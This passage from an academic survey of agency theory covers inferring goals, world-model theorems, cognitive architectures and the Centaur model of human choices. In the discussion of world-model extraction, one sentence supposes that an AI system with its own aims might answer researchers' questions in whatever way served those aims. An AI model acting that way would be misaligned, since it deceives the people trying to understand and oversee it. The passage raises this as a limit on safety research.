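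Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple accounts doesn't solve the problem. They measure complexity as Legg does, by the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for the tea-maker's policy takes a million bits, and the instructions for turning an account into a policy, or a policy into one of the strange accounts, take at most 100 bits. No account can be shorter than 999,900 bits, because adding the instructions to it would then give a program for the policy shorter than a million bits. The account in which she wants nothing takes at most 1,000,100 bits, so it is within 200 bits of the simplest. The account in which she tries to avoid tea is about as simple as the one in which she wants it, since it only adds two minus signs, one to her goals and one to her planner.

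These results assume a reasonable programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the correct account. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most people would accept is considerably more complex than the strange ones. They reason that it has to describe each bias in detail, including, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

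Separating goals from planning errors also requires deciding what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about choices like those in Allais's example, where many prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble. Some thought this preference was rational and others didn't, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Someone might choose the guaranteed million because she values certainty, which is a goal, or because she misjudges small probabilities, which is a planning error.

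One might object that, by similar reasoning, no one could discover the laws of physics. Someone could replace the laws and the starting positions of the planets with a single program that outputs everything the planets do. But the shortest such program would probably contain the laws, and a physicist who read it could find them. Likewise, the shortest program for the tea-maker's policy might contain a recognisable planner and goal.

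This is a good reason not to conclude that goals are unknowable, but it requires looking at how the program works, not only at its output or length. The two cases also differ in an important way, because an astronomer can use either of two accounts of the planets that make the same predictions, while an assistant trying to help the tea-maker needs to know whether she wants the tea.

The usual solution is to assume something about the planner. Many methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often, with probabilities proportional to e^(βU). This is Ortega and Braun's formula with equal priors. Suppose the tea-maker chooses tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time. Tea's utility must then be higher by 2 if β is 1, and by 1 if β is 2. If β is −1, so that she tends to choose what she likes less, coffee's utility must be higher by 2.

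Observing her in a task with a known goal could settle this. Suppose she plays a game for points and, when one of two options is worth one point more, picks it 73 per cent of the time. If she wants points as much as the observer thinks, β is 1. If she also plans the same way in the kitchen, she prefers tea by 2. Armstrong and Mindermann describe later work that learns a planner from examples in which the reward is known, or starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit what a person does. They call this a promising first attempt.

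The assumption of noisy rationality can mislead researchers when people repeat the same mistake. Someone who forgets her lunch every Monday would seem to dislike lunch on Mondays. Other researchers therefore include particular biases in their models, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infer the biases and the preferences together. This method works only for the biases they include.

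Armstrong and Mindermann call the necessary additions normative assumptions, because they concern what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are irrational. Studying goals separately therefore requires at least a rough theory of planning, which could come from other tasks or from evidence about how the agent works inside. Some theorems also derive an agent's world model from its behaviour, but they assume that the agent pursues its goals fairly well.

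### Dividing agents by activity

Agents may not divide into goals, perception, planning and action. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in the 1980s and early 1990s that researchers should divide agents by activity instead. Each part would connect sensing to acting and do something useful on its own, such as avoiding obstacles.

One of his robots, Allen, had three such layers. The lowest kept it away from anything its sonar detected, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. The lowest layer worked before Brooks added the others. No part of the robot built a complete map for the rest to use.

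A later robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's offices. Its arm started to reach when it detected that the wheels had stopped, without any instruction from the part that drove them. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. The robot's parts coordinated through the state of the robot and the world, somewhat like Witsenhausen's controllers, which coordinate through the state they both affect.

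Brooks's approach is still a way of studying agency in pieces. It suits tasks in which the world provides the necessary information at the right time. It is less suitable for making tea, because the tea-maker has to remember where she saw the kettle and fill it before she needs boiling water. Someone could add a layer that remembers and plans, but several activities would probably need it, and it would begin to look like the central system Brooks wanted to avoid.

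Philosophers have raised similar doubts about beliefs and desires, and not only for simple organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes claims that we can and should explain many human actions, or even all actions, without mental representations. Kim Sterelny argued that we can sometimes replace explanations that cite desires with equally good ones that cite drives, which may not represent anything.

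In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), the philosopher Susan Hurley objected to the usual division of the mind into perception, cognition and action, which she called the "classical sandwich", with perception and action as the bread and cognition as the filling. She argued that perception and action are more than means to each other, because what someone perceives can depend directly on what she is trying to do. For example, people with a newly paralysed eye muscle have reported that the scene seems to jump when they try to look to one side, though neither the eye nor the image on it has moved. Hurley suggested that the mind might consist of many loops, each running from sensing to acting and back through the world, and that thinking might arise from how they work together.

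The café's original urn shows how Hurley and the control theorists could both be right. With a thermometer variance of 1, one can combine the estimator and the controller into a single rule:

uₜ = 0.146 uₜ₋₁ − 0.382 yₜ

The controller multiplies its last adjustment by 0.146 and subtracts 0.382 times the latest reading. It behaves exactly as before, but it no longer calculates an estimate of the temperature. If the variance rises to 2, both numbers change, to 0.191 and 0.309, so someone who studied only this rule wouldn't notice that half of the original design had stayed the same.

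The separation principle is therefore a fact about the problem, and a controller that solves the problem may have no separate parts. A theorist can use the principle to work out what the controller should do, even though a neuroscientist who looked inside for an estimator might not find one. Similarly, finding that a brain mixes perception with action wouldn't show that the best theory has to mix them.

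### When separate study is safe

Perception can have its own theory if the agent's actions don't affect what it can learn, and if its estimates contain everything that matters to its choices. With several controllers, the later ones also need to know what the earlier ones knew. For beliefs, goals and planning, the difficulty is finding out what they are. A researcher can study one of them separately if she knows enough about the other two from evidence other than the behaviour she is trying to explain.

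The tea-maker only sometimes meets these conditions. Searching for the kettle is dual control, since she moves her eyes to learn something, and where she looks depends on what she wants. Once her hand is moving towards the kettle, the problem is closer to the café's original urn, and researchers have modelled reaching with similar equations. But larger muscle commands produce more variable movements, so how she moves affects how uncertain she is about where her hand will be. Emanuel Todorov, who studies the control of movement, pointed out in 2005 that the best estimator and the best controller then depend on each other.

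Researchers can check for such dependence by changing one aspect of a problem and seeing whether the best solution for another changes too. A less accurate thermometer left K at 0.618, but it would change how far the controller should turn an unlabelled dial.

They can also measure how much treating the aspects separately increases the loss when the conditions don't hold. Separate design doesn't increase the loss for the original urn. It nearly doubles the loss with the unlabelled dial, from 4.25 to 8, and in Witsenhausen's benchmark the loss under the best linear rules is almost six times that under the best known rules. For reaching, the increase may be small enough to ignore, but checking this would require measurements of real movements, because the increase depends on how quickly the noise grows with the command.

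## What competent behaviour implies about an agent's insides

An observer who knows neither an agent's goals nor its beliefs often can't work out either from its choices. But if she sets the goals herself and the agent reliably achieves them, she can infer what it must know about its surroundings. Several theorems make this precise by showing that an agent with a certain competence must also have a certain kind of world model. They connect these two aspects of agency, but they don't derive all of agency from one set of principles.

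### The good regulator theorem

The best-known result of this kind comes from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that a designer must model the system to be controlled. They claimed to prove that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic to that system, or have the same structure.

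Suppose a café's heater has three settings, and the café reaches 20°C only if the heater is on low on a warm day, medium on a mild day or high on a cold day. Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by the outcome's entropy. The best regulator here matches the setting to the weather, so anyone who saw the setting could tell whether the day was warm, mild or cold.

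The theorem establishes that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. If two responses to a mild day led to different temperatures, using both would add variation, and if they led to the same temperature, using both would be a needless complication.

This is much weaker than the title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the regulator's response could be trivial, a criticism they credit to John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations. If the café were so well insulated that the medium setting always produced 20°C, the best and simplest regulator would be a heater stuck on medium. It would count as a model of the weather, although its setting would be the same in a heatwave and a blizzard. Even the rule with three settings leaves out how often cold days follow mild ones, and what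 would happen if someone chose the wrong setting. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a comfortable café, since a regulator that kept it at exactly 5°C would have equally low entropy.

### Selection theorems

In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed looking for better results about what agents are like inside. A selection theorem would describe the kind of agent that natural selection, machine learning or market competition favours across many kinds of environment. Wentworth wants to know what kinds of things goals and world models are, and how they fit together. Theorists disagree even about what goals apply to. In arguments about coherent choice, utilities belong to the outcomes of bets, while AI researchers often assign them to states or histories of the world. People seem to care about things they know only through their world models, such as whether a friend is happy.

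A selection theorem can cover a single aspect of agency. One such theorem concerns an agent that can't rank coffee against tea, but avoids needless losses by remembering what it has given up. One can describe this agent as having several utility functions and never settling for an outcome that is worse by one of them and no better by any other. As Wentworth says, this description reveals very little about the agent's world model or internal architecture.

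It shows that any other strategy is strictly worse than some available alternative, but not that evolution or training will find that alternative. The two results below are limited in the same way, since they describe what a competent agent must have and not how competent agents come about.

### Coping with a changed world

Richens and Everitt ask what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They represent the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. Such a network also predicts the effects of interventions. For example, a lit fridge lamp and fresh milk usually occur together because both depend on the power supply, but the network predicts that unscrewing the bulb won't turn the milk sour.

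They prove that, in almost all environments that meet their assumptions, one can reconstruct the network from the agent's best decisions under a large enough set of interventions. The method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the tea-maker's utilities are again 10 for tea with fresh milk, 0 for tea with sour milk and 6 for black tea. A researcher wants to find out r, the probability that milk is still fresh after a night with the fridge switched off. She tells the tea-maker that with probability q the fridge was off all night, and that otherwise someone has just replaced the milk with a fresh carton. The expected utility of adding milk is then

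10 × (qr + 1 − q)

The tea-maker adds milk when q is small and drinks her tea black when q is large. If she switches at q = 0.5, the two options must be equally good there, so 10 × (0.5r + 0.5) = 6 and r = 0.2.

With the fridge on, she normally adds milk, so the researcher mixes that case with a carton that is certainly sour. If she stops adding it when the probability of the fridge case falls to 2/3, then 10 × (2/3)r = 6, and r = 0.9. The difference between 0.2 and 0.9 shows that turning off the fridge affects the milk. If the researcher had asked about unscrewing the bulb instead, the tea-maker would have changed her decision at the same point whether the bulb was in or out. By repeating this, the researcher can work back from the variables that directly affect utility to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

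Real agents make mistakes. Suppose the tea-maker may lose up to 0.4 units of utility through a poor choice. She could then switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the researcher's estimate of r could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27. If she loses at most 0.2, the estimate will be between 0.16 and 0.24. Richens and Everitt prove that this pattern is general, with the error in the estimate growing in proportion to the loss when losses are small. Their method may miss weak causal links, but it won't show links that don't exist.

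They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct network can find a nearly optimal policy after any such change. This holds for any utility function defined on the variables in the network, so an agent that is robust enough in pursuing one goal already has the information needed to pursue other goals that depend on the same variables.

Richens and Everitt ran a test on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a yes-or-no decision. They recovered the causal structure much more accurately than by guessing, even from agents that lost a relatively large amount of utility.

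The theorem makes strong assumptions. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters, including mixtures of changes, though it is told what has changed. The researcher has to know the agent's utilities and which variables exist. The right decision has to depend on the state of the world, or the agent would have nothing to learn. The agent's decision also can't affect the circumstances that determine its utility. This condition holds for a doctor making a diagnosis but rules out most control tasks, such as filling a kettle. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop it.

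Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. If they are right, the theorem connects agency with causal knowledge, but only for agents that adapt well to a wide range of changes. A mouse that learns to turn left when the cheese moves fits their definition but needs very little causal knowledge.

### Achieving varied goals

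The second result is about agents that can pursue many goals in an environment whose rules don't change. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes a Markov decision process without rewards. The process has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one and can eventually get from any state to any other. The transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, stay the same.

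A goal is a series of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such series. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest series. The agent takes a goal as input and follows a deterministic policy. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. An agent with δ = 0.1, for example, succeeds at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or was trained.

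To see how a researcher could recover a transition probability, suppose a kitchen robot has a gas ring with an unreliable igniter. The igniter lights the gas with a probability of 0.7, but the researcher doesn't know that. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can first press the igniter as a signal, and then get the ring to light at most k times in ten tries. Or it can first turn on the tap as a signal, and then get the ring to light more than k times in ten tries. It has to turn off the gas between tries. Nothing it does can change the odds of a try, so it should choose whichever result is more likely:

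| k | Chance of at most k lights | Chance of more than k lights | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Turn on the tap |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Turn on the tap |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Press the igniter |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Press the igniter |

A perfect robot changes its first action at k = 7. The algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The researcher only needs to know what the robot would do first, so nobody has to light the ring.

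A robot with δ = 0.5 might change its first action at 6, 7 or 8, for an estimate between 0.55 and 0.75. It can't change at 5, because it would then be choosing a result with a probability of 0.15 over one with a probability of 0.85. In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, because each try involves two subgoals and the signal is one more. For the igniter, the largest possible errors are:

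| Tries | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect one must have accurate information about the igniter if it can handle goals that involve 1,000 tries. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n.

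Rare events are an exception. Suppose the igniter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking on each try. Over 500 tries, it will most likely never break (probability 0.61). In this kind of either-or question with up to 500 tries, a perfect robot would therefore choose as if the igniter were unbreakable, even though its owner might care a great deal about the difference.

### Agents that look one step ahead

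Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose the robot has to light the ring with its next action and can use the igniter or a match. It needs to know which is more likely to work, but it would choose the igniter whether the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. In the extreme case, every action has the same effects, and any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are. So no procedure can bound even one transition probability from such an agent's choices.

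The choices still contain some information. If the robot is perfect and picks the igniter, the igniter must be at least as likely to work as the match. An agent of this kind needs to rank its actions but doesn't need a model that could simulate its surroundings. Many simple machines and organisms may be like this, including bacteria searching for food.

This limits Richens and colleagues' argument against Rodney Brooks, who held that the world is its own best model. Brooks's can-collecting robot had one task and responded mostly to what was in front of it, so the theorem doesn't imply that it contained a model. The theorem would imply a model in a robot that could carry out any long series of household tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, whether or not its designers give it a separate component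 for that model.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, trained ten agents for each amount, and asked them about goals of different depths. The average errors in the recovered probabilities include these:

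| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because they did well on average. Extra experience helped much more than deeper questions did. With 10,000 steps, an agent would try each action in each state about 100 times, so its estimate of a probability of 0.2 would be off by about 0.03 on average. The algorithm seems to have recovered about as much as the agents could have learned.

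However, each agent learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to plan. The algorithm had access only to the agent's choices, so the experiment is good evidence that one can recover a model from an agent's choices when the agent has one. The experiment doesn't test the more surprising implication that competent agents built without a model have one anyway, so only the proof supports it.

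### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues prove that a competent agent's policy contains a world model, in the sense that the model can be calculated from the policy. A railway timetable contains the average speed of every train in the same sense. Anyone with a map could calculate the speeds, though nobody wrote them down and the railway may never use them. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

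The policy here is also very large, since it specifies an action for every goal and every history. The test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Finding each probability to within one part in 600 takes about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range, or about 20,000 questions in all. The information must come from the agent, because the researcher learns about the environment only from its answers, although she arguably does much of the work of building the model.

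To show that an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe work on a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in its internal activity, and when they altered it, the language model's predictions changed to match. This is better evidence of use, although a representation of the present board is not a model of how moves change it. *General agents contain world models* defines a world model as an approximation of the transition probabilities, but other researchers use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it can also refer to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. A proof about one of these need not apply to the others.

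The assumption that the agent sees everything is a more serious restriction, because the tea-maker can't see whether the milk is fresh. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and those that choose partly at random. It also proves that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model. But if two accounts of the fridge's insides always led to the same observations and results, the tea-maker couldn't learn which was true, and wouldn't need to know in order to be competent.

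### Studying world models apart from goals

Planning uses a world model and a goal to produce a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method of inferring goals from behaviour, uses a world model and a policy to look for the goal. Richens and colleagues address the remaining case, recovering the world model from a policy and its goals. This work unifies the aspects of agency by linking their models, since each aspect constrains the others but none reduces to the rest.

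The links also depend on the agent's competence. The tea-maker's choices fit several combinations of beliefs and utilities, and Savage's theorem can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts completely at random. The researcher can remove this ambiguity by setting the goal and assuming that the agent is good at achieving it, but that assumption is hard to check independently. To find out whether the robot succeeds at its gas-ring goals, she would have to watch it try, and she could then just count how often the ring lit. The method is most useful when the robot's success at other tasks gives her reason to trust it on this one.

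Neither theorem explains where goals come from. The researcher supplies the goal in one and already knows the utility function in the other. A person might refuse to pursue a pointless goal about lighting a gas ring, and an AI system with its own aims might answer in whatever way served those aims. Richens and colleagues hope that extracting world models from capable AI systems could make those systems safer, but this would require the systems to pursue the goals people gave them, at least during the extraction.

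If the agent does meet the assumptions, its world model is a good candidate for separate study. The igniter lights with the same probability whether the robot wants tea or soup, so the robot can use one table of probabilities for every goal. What a narrower agent's model has to include depends on its goals. Richens and Everitt's method recovers only the variables that affect the agent's utility, directly or through its decisions, so the tea-maker's choices could reveal what she knows about the fridge but not about the wallpaper.

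Even a general agent may need different knowledge for different kinds of competence. Suppose switching on a kettle produces steam and a whistle together 70 per cent of the time, and neither otherwise. An agent in an unchanging kitchen needs only this fact to plan for any combination of steam and whistling. If someone might block the whistle, the agent also has to know that the steam causes the whistle and not the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. A researcher can therefore study an agent's world model without knowing its current goal, but she needs to know what range of goals and changes the agent can handle.

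## What attempts at integration across fields have achieved

The theorems about world models link two aspects of agency, but only for agents that meet strict assumptions. Psychologists and AI researchers have spent fifty years trying to link many more aspects in working models of people and machines. Their successes and failures are evidence about how much of agency one theory could cover.

### Twenty questions with nature

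In 1973 Allen Newell, who worked on both psychology and AI at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on a set of conference papers that he thought were good but together achieved little. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and about two dozen either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether people search their memories one item at a time or all at once. He compared this to playing twenty questions with nature, and feared that thirty more years of it would produce only more phenomena and questions.

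One difficulty was that people can do the same task in different ways. Suppose half the volunteers in an experiment work out 8 + 7 by counting up from 8, which takes 3 seconds, and the other half remember the answer, which takes 1 second. The average of 2 seconds matches neither method, so a psychologist who tried to explain it would be describing a mental process that nobody used. Newell wanted models to specify how a person decides what to do next, so that the method was explicit.

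Allen Newell suggested building complete models of whole tasks, studying one complicated task such as chess thoroughly, or writing a single program that could do many tasks. He developed the last idea in his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. If one theory has to cover many experiments, a modeller who chooses a number to explain one result can't change it to explain the next, so even a small experiment constrains the whole theory.

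### From a word to a keystroke

A cognitive architecture is a program that supplies the fixed machinery of a mind, such as its memories and its way of choosing the next step. The modeller adds the knowledge that a task requires. One of the most widely used is ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. Suppose a volunteer has learned which of two keys goes with each of several words, and a word appears on a screen. An ACT-R model of the volunteer might go through these steps:

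| Step | Component | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule: something has appeared, so look at it | Procedural memory | 50 |
| Identify the word | Vision | 85 |
| Apply a rule: the word is known, so try to recall its key | Procedural memory | 50 |
| Recall the key | Declarative memory | 200 |
| Apply a rule: the key is known, so press it | Procedural memory | 50 |
| Press the key | Motor system | 210 |
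| Total | | 645 |

The time for recall depends on how often and how recently the model has used the fact. Leaving out the effects of context and chance, it is

time = F / Σ tⱼ^(−0.5)

where tⱼ is the number of seconds since the jth use and F sets the scale. If the model used the fact 100 and 400 seconds ago and F is 0.03 seconds, recall takes 0.03 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 0.2 seconds. Two hours later it would take about 1.3 seconds, and the whole response about 1.7.

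The modeller writes the rules and chooses F, but normally keeps the 50 milliseconds per rule and the exponent of −0.5 for every task, so researchers can combine models that were built separately. In the early 2000s Dario Salvucci joined an ACT-R model of driving to models of several ways of dialling a phone, and predicted how much each dialling method would disturb the driver's steering. Experiments in a driving simulator broadly confirmed the predictions. Separate theories of driving and dialling could not have produced them without some account of how the two tasks compete.

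Soar, the architecture Newell used as his main example in 1990, puts more emphasis on what happens when an agent's rules don't determine what it should do next. Suppose a Soar model of the tea-maker could either fill the kettle or fetch the tea, and has no rule for choosing between them. It sets a subgoal of choosing, works out what each action would lead to, decides to fill the kettle, and stores that choice as a new rule. Next time it fills the kettle without deliberating. Planning, acting and learning are therefore parts of one process in Soar.

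Both architectures unify the mechanisms of thought much more than its contents. Modellers still have to give the model its goals and most of its knowledge, and two modellers may write different rules that predict the same response times.

### Testing an architecture against the brain

By 2017 several cognitive architectures had become similar enough for their developers to write down what they shared. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on Soar, ACT-R and a newer architecture called Sigma, proposed what researchers now call the Common Model of Cognition. Its five components are perception, action, working memory, declarative memory for facts and procedural memory for skills. Working memory connects the others. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, procedural memory selects one thing to do, and longer activities, such as making tea, consist of many cycles.

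Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the Common Model of Cognition in 2021 on brain scans of 200 people doing seven tasks, covering a wide range of mental abilities. They matched each component of the model to a brain region, for example procedural memory to the basal ganglia, and used the model's connections to predict which regions should influence which. They then compared the model with six rivals, three that arranged the regions in a hierarchy and three in which one region acted as a hub for the rest. The Common Model fitted the data much better than every rival, on each task and overall.

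This is better evidence for an architecture than its success at reproducing response times, because a different arrangement could have fit the scans better. But Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom were among Stocco's co-authors, and the test could only rank the seven arrangements it included. It also tested only the connections between regions, which could match the Common Model's predictions even if memories didn't fade as they do in ACT-R, or if people didn't choose actions by applying rules.

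### A shared vocabulary

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, looked for agreement across a wider range of fields. In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* (2022), he argues that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share much of a model of agents but describe it in different words:

| Sutton's term | Psychology | Control theory |
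|---|---|---|
| Agent | Organism | Controller |
| World | Environment | Plant |
| Observation | Stimulus | State |
| Action | Response | Control signal |
| Value function | Related to secondary reinforcement | Cost-to-go function |

He avoids terms that belong too obviously to one field, such as "organism", which would make it harder to think of the agent as a machine.

Sutton's agent has four components. Perception turns everything the agent has observed and done into a summary, the subjective state. The tea-maker's subjective state might be that the kettle is full but off and the milk is probably fresh. The reactive policy quickly chooses an action based on the subjective state. The value function estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and the transition model predicts which state would follow each action. The tea-maker plans by using the transition model to imagine switching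 on the kettle, rating the result with the value function, and adjusting her reactive policy to favour actions with good results.

Ideas that cross between fields can be very productive. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the difference between what it expected and what it got:

error = reward + value of the new state − value of the old state

Work on learning machines gave neuroscientists a precise prediction about dopamine neurons. Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets juice worth 1. Before it has learned what the tone means, it expects nothing, so the prediction error is 1 when the juice arrives. Afterwards, the tone raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so the error is 1 at the tone and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the juice. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons respond in much this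 way, though their account faces the rival hypotheses that Colombo and Wright described.

Sutton includes in his model only what many of the fields accept. He leaves out language, three-dimensional space and other agents, and does not explain curiosity or exploration. He also leaves out one of his own favourite ideas, that agents develop abstract concepts by setting themselves extra tasks, because too few researchers accept it. He presents the model as a starting point, a standard against which people can compare new designs.

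The rule makes the model widely acceptable, but a neutral word can hide a difference. Sutton says that economists call value functions utility functions, though he notes that economists first used utility functions as inputs to their calculations. The tea-maker's utility of 10 for tea with fresh milk is an input of this kind. The value of a full kettle has to be calculated from what she will do next, since the kettle is worth little if she never switches it on. Hallgren's comparison of six fields raised the same doubt about the word "goal".

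### A field without a standard agent

Although reinforcement learning is about agents, its researchers have no standard model of one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that researchers do have a standard model of an environment, the Markov decision process, and can prove things about all such processes. For example, each has at least one best policy that always chooses the same action in the same state. A particular learning algorithm can't serve as the standard model of an agent, because it is only one of the things that could be going on inside an agent.

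They call this emphasis on environments a dogma, and think it makes some questions hard even to ask in general terms, such as where an agent ends and how its limited resources affect it. They want a standard model that might let researchers discover general laws of agents, "if they exist".

The second dogma is that learning means finding a solution and then stopping. Suppose 90 per cent of the first 1,000 cartons of milk a café gets from a supplier are fresh, but only half of the next 100 are. An agent that treats the proportion as fixed would estimate it at 950 / 1,100, or 86 per cent, while one that expects change and counts only the last 100 would estimate it at 50 per cent. Abel and colleagues want researchers to study agents that keep adapting, perhaps without ever reaching a final solution.

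The third assumption is that one can express every goal as maximising a total reward. Michael Bowling and colleagues have proved that this is possible only if the goal meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and a fifth about preferences over time. A goal under which happiness and justice can't be compared would fail the first condition, completeness. Abel and colleagues therefore want researchers to consider other ways of representing goals as well.

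Sutton included total reward in his common model because so many fields use it. Agreement between fields is some evidence that an idea is useful, but if every field borrowed the idea from the same source, it may also be a limitation they share. A model that includes only what every field accepts cannot correct that limitation.

A standard model of one agent might not be enough either. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue that groups of fairly simple AI agents can gain abilities, such as better causal reasoning, by interacting with one another, people and their surroundings. They call for a theory of such systems that draws on psychology, neuroscience, sociology and biology. They have not yet developed that theory, and questions about how the interactions work remain open.

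### Sixty thousand people in one model

The most ambitious recent attempt to cover many experiments with one model relies on data instead of agreed components. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, collected results from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each experiment as text, including its instructions and everything the participant did. They then built a model, also called Centaur, by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' responses. They left the original model unchanged and trained only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of its size. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

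Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of training, and also tested Centaur on experiments it had not seen. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, one offered three options where similar experiments in the training data had two, and one asked people questions about logic. Their scores convert into the probability that each model gave, on a geometric average, to the response people actually made:

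| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialist psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| New story | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Third option | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Logic questions | 0.19 | 0.15 | None available |

Centaur did better than the specialist models with new participants in all but one of the experiments where they were compared. The specialist model used for three options did especially badly, scoring hardly better than random guessing (0.33). But its parameters came from an experiment with two options, so the result shows that it transferred poorly. It might have done much better after refitting.

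Centaur could also take part in experiments, with its own earlier choices as input. In one, it showed about as much deliberate exploration as people do. In another, it predicted people's choices in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but an artificial agent's choices with only 35 per cent. People are also better at predicting other people than this agent.

### Does prediction explain anything?

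Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, accept that Centaur predicts well, but think it leads away from a unified theory of cognition and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Some of them, including Lebiere and Stocco, have a stake in older architectures such as ACT-R and Soar. The paper's main objection is that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of thought. ACT-R and Soar rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could presumably learn to predict even that if it were in the training data.

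They also ask what anyone would have learned if Centaur had failed. The fault could have been in the data, the training method, the language model's design or any of its 70 billion parameters, and none of these is a claim about how people think. They note that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for each choice in its data. That figure overstates how freely Centaur could fit the data, because training adjusted only about ten parameters per choice, but even ten is a lot compared with a specialist model.

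Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur and the participants did different tasks. In one experiment, people saw colours and had to press a button quickly for one of them. Centaur received a text description of the colours, along with the times that people had taken. Nobody tested whether people would behave the same way with the text version. Binz and colleagues did find that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it, but Centaur, unlike ACT-R, does not specify how long any mental step lasts.

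In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, critics Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) also tested Centaur outside the original experiments and found that it recalled far more digits than people can and gave superhuman reaction times. The title of a paper by other critics, *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suggests a reason. When researchers removed the instructions, or replaced them with misleading ones, Centaur still generally predicted people better than the specialist models did.

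Centaur could do this by picking up habits. If someone presses the left button 80 per cent of the time, a predictor using only that fact would score 0.61 on the measure in the table, above the specialists' average of 0.57. Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices, while Binz and colleagues fitted each specialist model with one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur's advantage may therefore come partly from learning each person's tendencies and only partly from a better account of how people think.

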